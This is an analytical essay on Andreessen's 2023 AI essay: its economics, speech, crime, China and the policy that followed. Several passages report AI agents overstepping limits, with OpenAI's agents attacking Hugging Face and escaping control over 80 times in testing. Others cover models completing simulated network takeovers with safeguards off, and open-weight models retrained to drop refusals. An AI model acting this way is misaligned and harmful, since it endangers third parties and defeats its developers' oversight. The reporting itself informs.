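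But lower prices and higher wages both come out of the same productivity gain. In the example above, each worker produces twice as much and each unit sells for half as much, so an hour of work brings in the same revenue as before, and the employer has no reason to pay more. The cheaper product does raise the workers' real wages, but they benefit no more than anyone else who buys it.

Marginal productivity can also fall while average productivity rises. Suppose ten people in a warehouse move 1,000 boxes an hour. After the owner installs robots, five people move 2,000, so output per person rises from 100 boxes to 400. But if the robots do the lifting and five people are enough to watch them, a sixth would add almost nothing, so no employer would pay much to hire one. Technology raises pay when it makes an additional person more useful, as a spreadsheet does for a financial analyst, and over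 the long run it has mostly done so.

George expects AI to do the same, helping some workers more than it replaces others. Part of his evidence is that executives on earnings calls mention AI that augments workers about eight times as often as AI that substitutes for them. But what companies tell investors about their plans may differ from what they do.

### If machines did all the work

Andreessen anticipates the reply that AI is different because it could replace all human labour. If it did, he argues, productivity growth would be "absolutely stratospheric", prices would drop almost to zero, and spending power would soar. Entrepreneurs would create new industries and employ "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the demand. If AI then took over those jobs too, the cycle would repeat, with wages rising each time.

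Andreessen doesn't explain why entrepreneurs would hire people rather than use machines. Suppose a machine can do an hour of some job as well as a person for $2. No employer will then pay a person more than $2 for that hour, whatever the demand for the work. New industries don't help if the machine can do the new jobs equally well. Because the lump of labour argument is a fallacy, work need not run out, but wages can still collapse. Americans travelled and shipped far more after the car arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million to about 3 million by 1960.

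A worker whose pay fell from $20 an hour to $2 would be no worse off if the things they bought cost a tenth as much. But housing might not become that much cheaper. Cheap labour does not create more land, and Andreessen himself names housing as one of the sectors most resistant to new technology.

Economists have a better reply, comparative advantage, which Andreessen doesn't use here. An employer can gain by hiring someone who is worse at everything, because the better worker's time has other uses. Say an hour of machine time can produce $100 worth of research or check ten tax returns, and a person can check one return an hour. If every machine is busy, using one to check ten returns costs $100 in lost research, or $10 a return. The employer therefore gains by hiring a person to check returns for less than $10 an hour.

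This only works while machine time stays scarce. If anyone can add another machine for $2 an hour, checking a return costs 20 cents, so an hour of the person's work is worth 20 cents. Computing power is scarce for now, and a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists a coming "supply crunch" among the topics he discussed. But in his argument about inequality, Andreessen expects competition to keep lowering the price of AI until everyone on the planet can afford it. As the price falls, comparative advantage protects wages less. Some people would still earn more because customers want a human being, as many do for nursing or singing, but then the machine is not doing equal work.

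In *AI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects "a very high correlation" between the jobs AI can do and the jobs it ends up doing. He is responding to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued that power decides who is replaced, and that American car dealers survived the internet because laws protected them. Mowshowitz accepts that power matters, but thinks writers were losing work to ChatGPT mainly because employers no longer found their work worth what it cost. In *The Dial of Progress*, he lists lost jobs and possibly greater inequality among the downsides of progress that he would accept.

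The economist Anton Korinek takes the limiting case more seriously as a forecast. He argues that if researchers succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Andreessen may agree. The headline of *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor* (Shin, 2023) presents this as his best-case scenario. But most people live on wages, so an economy that doesn't need their labour is a utopia for them only if they have some other income. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post added that ordinary people would also lose the bargaining power that scarce labour has given them, because "economically useless humans can't go on strike".

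### Access and income

Andreessen argues that the fear of inequality repeats a mistake Marx made. He says the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. His example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first, used the money to develop a cheaper car, and then planned an even cheaper one. He concludes that greed leads owners to spread a technology to everybody, and that the customers "capture most of the generated value". He points out that Microsoft and Google were already offering advanced AI for free.

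Andreessen links his claim about value to a summary of a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept about 2 percent of the total social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. The summary supports the claim, which makes this one of the better-sourced passages in the essay.

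However, a small share of an enormous gain can still be a fortune. If AI were worth $10 trillion a year to humanity, 2 percent would give its makers $200 billion a year. Andreessen notes that the Tesla plan made Elon Musk the richest man in the world, so his own example combines wide access with concentrated wealth. Nordhaus also did not measure how income is divided between workers and owners of capital, and a person with free access to an excellent chatbot may still have no wage.

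Dwarkesh Patel, who disagrees with Andreessen about extinction, agrees with him that fears about inequality are overstated. The futurist Ross Dawson disagrees in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*. He wrote his comments at an event where participants wrote counterarguments to each of the essay's sentences. If AI is as valuable as Andreessen says, Dawson argues, it would be extraordinary if the companies that own the most popular systems did not collect a very high proportion of that value. He adds that workers' share of American GDP has fallen well below any level before 2008, and that wealth can move away from workers without anyone intending to take it.

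Dawson doesn't explain why AI should differ so much from the innovations that Nordhaus studied. One possible reason is that few companies can afford to train the best models, and if rivals can't catch up, the leaders can keep prices high. Andreessen explicitly bases his forecast on "a free market" in which companies compete furiously. Open-weight models support that assumption because they limit what anyone can charge. But even fierce competition among AI companies would not replace the income of someone who had lost their job.

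By 2026 this fear had a new name, the "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* explains that many people building AI think others have only a limited time to accumulate wealth before machines replace human labour and everyone is stuck in their current class. George answers that the very rich have to spend their money somewhere, and that this will create new service industries, as it has before. This argument holds as long as the rich want people, rather than machines, to serve them.

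George also cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that automation would lead to a 15-hour week. George says Keynes was wrong because people found new things to do. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes (2026) replied that nobody could ever live on 15 hours' pay, because the new wealth was not shared. Both explanations are probably partly true. People want things their great-grandparents never had, and many also couldn't pay their rent by working two days a week.

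### The labour market so far

The overall figures favour Andreessen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, reviews the research that George cites. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper found no meaningful change in total employment. In surveys used by the Atlanta Fed, more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, with about as many increases as decreases. Lichtenberg adds that a16z has billions invested in AI, but says the studies are real.

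These results count against the claim that mass unemployment has begun, but they aren't evidence of the record job growth that Andreessen predicted, or of the "massive jobs boom" that he promised in an April 2026 post quoted in *AI's permanent underclass problem*. George argues in a footnote that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, because of the construction workers and electricians building data centres. But those jobs come from investment, and many could disappear when the building slows. They don't show that cheaper goods are creating new demand elsewhere.

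Young workers are the main exception. Using payroll records, researchers at Stanford found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 16 percent since late 2022 relative to a comparison group. That decline can reflect reduced hiring as well as lost jobs. George notes that the research also found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists workers. He suggests other causes for the decline, such as the ordinary hiring cycle, and says that unemployment among young software engineers has returned to its trend. That and the Stanford finding could both be true if the young engineers took other work.

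Some occupations will probably shrink. George writes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of customer service representatives and medical transcriptionists to fall, and that the decline may already have begun. An occupation shrinks when demand for its service grows more slowly than output per worker, but total employment can still hold steady.

Total employment figures don't show whether people who lost their jobs found new ones that pay as well. George's account of travel agents leaves this out too. He reports that average pay at agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. That average covers only the agents who stayed, and it would rise even without any pay increases if the lowest-paid agents left.

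George's favourite example of a job that AI improves is software engineering. He reports that software development jobs have been growing since the start of 2025, though he admits it is probably too soon to tell whether AI is the reason. He also treats the surge in code and a 60 percent annual rise in new apps as signs of new demand. But a count of new apps measures supply, and Andreessen's argument depends on customers wanting them. The benefits may also take time to appear, as they did with electric motors, which George says took decades to transform factories.

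### The speed of change

Much of the disagreement about jobs is about timing. In April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduced it to when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and how strongly and quickly new jobs will be created. It placed Andreessen among the "excited" and Korinek among the "alarmed". A third group, the "patient", expects companies to take decades to absorb AI.

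Andreessen has since moved somewhat closer to those who expect slow change. In 2023 he wrote that AI might cause the most dramatic economic boom of all time, and he described growth as "stratospheric" only in the case where machines replaced everyone. In the April 2026 podcast, according to a16z, he said that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because the world is messy and has eight billion people. Slow change would delay the boom, but it would also strengthen the essay's comparison with past technologies, since American farming took about a century to lose most of its workers, and many of them were not replaced when they retired.

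If change is fast, people will lose jobs before new ones appear. Dawson expects employment to stay strong but thinks the disruption to people's lives could still be brutal. George acknowledges "painful transitions" and supports retraining. The Carnegie Endowment also wants governments to try wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one.

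## Harmful speech, crime and China: the essay's policy plan

Retraining and wage insurance would both need a capable government. Andreessen trusts governments least on speech, the subject of the second fear he discusses, which is that hateful or false AI output will ruin society.

### Speech and the "control layer"

Andreessen grants that no platform can allow everything, since every country outlaws some content and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a company has a system for removing even the worst material, he argues, officials and activists will demand that it remove more and more. He says he saw this happen closely in social media, and he has sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008. He expects the same people to make the same demands of AI companies, where more is at stake because AI will probably be the "control layer" for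 everything. If people learn, work and apply for loans through AI, whoever sets its limits will have far more influence than a social media moderator.

He supports this with a history of the word "alignment", in which people who feared extinction spoke of "AI safety" and the newer term "AI alignment" is used by people who worry about social harms. He has this roughly backwards. By 2014 Stuart Russell was writing about "value alignment", and Yudkowsky's research institute was using the word for the problem of making a superintelligent machine pursue what people want. Researchers who studied bias and hateful output mostly called their field AI ethics or fairness. Companies did later use "alignment" for training chatbots to refuse offensive requests, so Andreessen was right that the word had spread.

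Patel and Jacobs both object that Andreessen lumps together people worried about extinction and people worried about offensive content. Jacobs remarks that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". The distinction matters because a person can oppose every speech code and still want to know whether an AI system will obey its makers.

Jacobs also complains that Andreessen never asks whether the harms occur. Andreessen discusses only who would impose the limits, but the harms could be real even if the censors are as bad as he says. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. A limit on that kind of output has little to do with the politics of what Andreessen calls the "coastal elites". Jacobs also cites the old legal maxim that the abuse of a thing does not rule out its use. If it did, he says, we could have no laws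 at all.

A reply in *WIRED* pointed out that Andreessen's suspicion of giving AI values is hard to reconcile with the tutor and mentor he promises every child. A tutor has to respond somehow when a child asks whether it is all right to cheat, or says that she has stopped eating, and any useful response reflects some view of what is good for her. Andreessen's question, "Whose human values?", is fair. His best answer is probably competition, with many companies offering different systems and parents choosing among them, but those systems would still have values.

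Governments have tried to steer AI output since 2023, as Andreessen predicted, but from several political directions. China's rules of August 2023 require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In 2024 California's Democratic legislature restricted deceptive AI-made election videos, and a federal judge blocked most of one of the laws within weeks. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. His order covers only government purchases, but a company that sells much the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for all its customers.

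One of the links Andreessen gives as evidence of pressure on social media is a post by Andrew Bailey, then the Republican attorney general of Missouri. Bailey was fighting federal officials in court over such pressure. In July 2025 he demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots, asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, had put Trump last.

Andreessen was right to worry about officials who want to control AI's answers, but he looked for them in the wrong place. He was also wrong that restrictions on speech inevitably expand. Elon Musk cut back moderation at Twitter after buying it in 2022, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025.

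The "control layer" became a practical question in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Andreessen's firm, a16z, introduced a podcast about the dispute by describing it as a collision between "AI power and state power". The government was demanding fewer limits on AI, a possibility Andreessen did not consider when he warned about censors.

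### Crime and the case for defence

Andreessen accepts only one of the fears about AI, that bad people will use it, though he calls this almost a tautology, since people can use any tool for good or ill. Jacobs fervently agrees with much of this but adds that no technology is neutral, because each makes some actions easier than others and so needs its own assessment.

Andreessen gives three reasons not to restrict AI because of criminals. The first is that hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. The second is that AI, unlike plutonium, is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses, so stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. The third is that the abilities that make AI dangerous also make it useful for defence.

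The law mostly failed to cover at least one bad use when Andreessen wrote. In June 2023, it was legal in much of the United States to publish a fake sexual image of a real adult without her consent. Andreessen says that if someone identifies a new bad use, "we ban that use", and Congress did make this one a federal crime, but not until May 2025. His technical remedy, cryptographic signatures that prove a picture is real, would not have helped the victims much either, because the picture harms them even when everyone knows it is fake.

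Punishment works best on people who expect to live to face it and who can do only limited damage before the police arrive. It would not deter a terrorist who intended to die in the epidemic he started, and no sentence could make up for the deaths. Governments therefore license explosives and inspect laboratories in advance, without banning chemistry. They can likewise require a company to test a powerful AI model before releasing it, make the company report accidents, or hold it liable for them. They can also control other things an attacker would need. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

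Regulating the most powerful systems also doesn't require watching every computer, because training such a system takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford. Andreessen's point is much stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### How much AI helps an attacker

The best evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing 22 steps on average.

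The institute then made a much harder network, Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers modelled likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not plant a way in. A model therefore had to find weaknesses the designers did not know they had left. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

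The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the institute put the median cost at $168. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

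The attack was easier than a real one because the models' safeguards were off, the setup error gave some extra access, and no security team was watching. Of these differences, the safeguards matter most for Andreessen's plan. An ordinary criminal using OpenAI's public service has to get past them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. If that gap holds, criminals may soon have similarly capable models without safeguards.

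OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute says its results support that rating for both Astra models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

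The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though it is older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, but these differences were not significant either.

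With so few people finishing in either group, a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026. Still, it shows that good instructions were not enough to turn beginners into virologists. A model can do all of a hacker's work because that work happens entirely on computers, but a biologist also needs practical laboratory skills.

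### Who builds the defences

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and AI has already helped defenders in at least one case. Sebastian Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened.

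Once a flaw is found, a defender still has to repair every affected machine without breaking anything that depends on it, while an attacker needs only one way in. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, which can itself cause glitches, and the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching. The disruption from patching may be temporary, since software with fewer holes is safer for years. Defence is slower in biology, because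 even if an AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test, manufacture and inject it.

Jacobs asks who will build these defences. Cyberdefence and biological defence are usually jobs for the state, and Andreessen spends most of the essay resisting the state. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen welcomes government as long as it pays people like him. Andreessen answers the question in his closing plan, where he wants governments to work "in partnership with the private sector". He doesn't say who would pay, or what would make a company fix a flaw that mainly endangers other people.

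### California's lawsuit

A court in San Francisco may now test the claim that existing law is enough. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two provisions much older than modern AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

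Bonta alleges that OpenAI committed fraud by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He also argues that the testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. He alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up its profits from these practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A company spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

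If Bonta wins, Andreessen will have a good example of an old law applying to a new technology. But he was writing about bad people who use AI, and in this case no criminal told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state therefore has to pursue a company for carelessness, using legal theories that no court has yet accepted for AI testing. It also had to wait for an attack. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, which suggests that old law is weakest when investigators need to find out what happened inside a laboratory. Partly to fill that gap, California passed a law in 2025 that requires leading developers to report serious safety incidents.

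### China

Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system of control through its telecoms networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. He takes his strategy from Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose."

The argument about China has been Andreessen's most effective in Washington. In July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he said that talks with officials there become "a completely different conversation" once the subject turns to China.

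Patel agrees that a Chinese lead would be bad, but he holds that a system nobody controls is dangerous whoever builds it. The case for racing at full speed therefore depends on the earlier claim that AI will stay under control. If it does, the main danger is coming second. But if control takes time to work out, a race leaves less time for it and might harm the winner too. Andreessen could reply that slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful rival. This is a serious reply, and it supports an agreement between the United States and China, if they could verify one. Andreessen's essay does not mention negotiation. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and more talks were due around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, which was recorded beforehand.

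His strategy also has to be consistent with his demand for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". When an American company publishes a model, people in China can download it as easily as Americans can. Andreessen addressed this in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (Cowen, 2024), where he said it is "really hard to do security without open source". He has a good case for ordinary software, because outsiders can find flaws in published code and everyone can then install the fix. Outsiders can also study a published model, but nobody can make the people who have already downloaded it switch to a safer version.

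So far AI models have mostly spread from China to the West, although in 2023 Andreessen wanted Western AI to dominate the world, "including ultimately inside China itself". On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies large and small are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record summarised their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Andreessen's firm has invested in both Airbnb and Cursor's maker.

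The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The second recommendation is close to Andreessen's programme, but the first is a regulatory barrier to open source, so he can't fully pursue both the race with China and an open market. In some ways the companies' choice fits his economics, since cheap models from a competitor lower costs for American businesses. A downloaded model can also run on a company's own machines without sending data to China, though its behaviour may still have hidden flaws. By February 2026, a16z's *Marc Andreessen* listed "why open source complicates the US-China competition" among the subjects of a conversation with him.

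Mallaby describes a wider version of the problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). American officials want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and he argues that these goals partly conflict. He also thinks the race may depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on who builds the smartest model first. Andreessen similarly wrote that the West should drive AI into its economy and society as fast as it can.

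### From the essay to the Manifesto

On 16 October 2023, four months after the essay, Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which covers technology and markets in general. It is 5,221 words long, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, treated it as a sequel to the June essay. The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in *Progress is good*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and called it a credo for a "Religion of Progress".

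Andreessen went further on AI in the Manifesto than he had in June. In the June essay he called developing AI a moral obligation, while in the Manifesto he wrote that slowing it down will cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". In June he had accepted one of the five fears and proposed defences against it, but now he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and even "risk management" as enemies. Techdirt's *New Year’s Message* (2023) objected that he was treating anyone who looks for better approaches as an enemy of progress, and argued that ignoring questions about concentrated power limits growth. Andreessen did write that the enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but his charge of murder makes that distinction hard to maintain.

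In July 2024, Andreessen and his partner, Ben Horowitz, turned these beliefs into a lobbying position. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024).

### What Washington adopted

The June essay ends with a five-part plan. Since January 2025 the federal government has moved towards nearly all of it.

| Andreessen's proposal in 2023 | Federal steps in 2025 |
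|---|---|
| Let big AI companies build as fast as they can, without a protected cartel | Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, under which developers of the most powerful models had to report safety tests to the government |
| Let startups compete, with neither obstacles nor government help | Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
| Put no barriers in the way of open source | The White House encouraged open-weight models in *America's AI Action Plan* |
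| Use AI with the private sector for defence, and against disease and other problems | The White House proposed a centre for sharing warnings about AI-related cyber threats, and Trump launched the Genesis Mission to apply AI to science |
| Make Western AI dominant everywhere, including in China | The White House promoted exports of American AI |

In *The State of American AI Policy*, Andreessen's partners Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed the move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", and gave China's rapid progress as one reason for it. China's progress makes it hard to tell how much Andreessen's arguments contributed, although he was also spending heavily on politics.

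US policy does not fully match the essay's plan. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and states have kept passing them. Trump's order on "woke" AI involves the government in decisions about model output, which Andreessen warned against. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Supporters of the sale argue that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Opponents think it gives a rival the computing power it lacks. The essay's slogan, "We win, they lose," is consistent with either position.

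Andreessen now advises the president as a member of the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), the notice for his conversation at that think tank on 25 June 2026. A month earlier he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he still expects AI's long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive, according to the episode summary in Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026). CSIS announced its event as a discussion of who bears the losses from AI and how to make them "survivable". Andreessen argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are now regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure rather than the technology itself, according to his firm's summary, Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).
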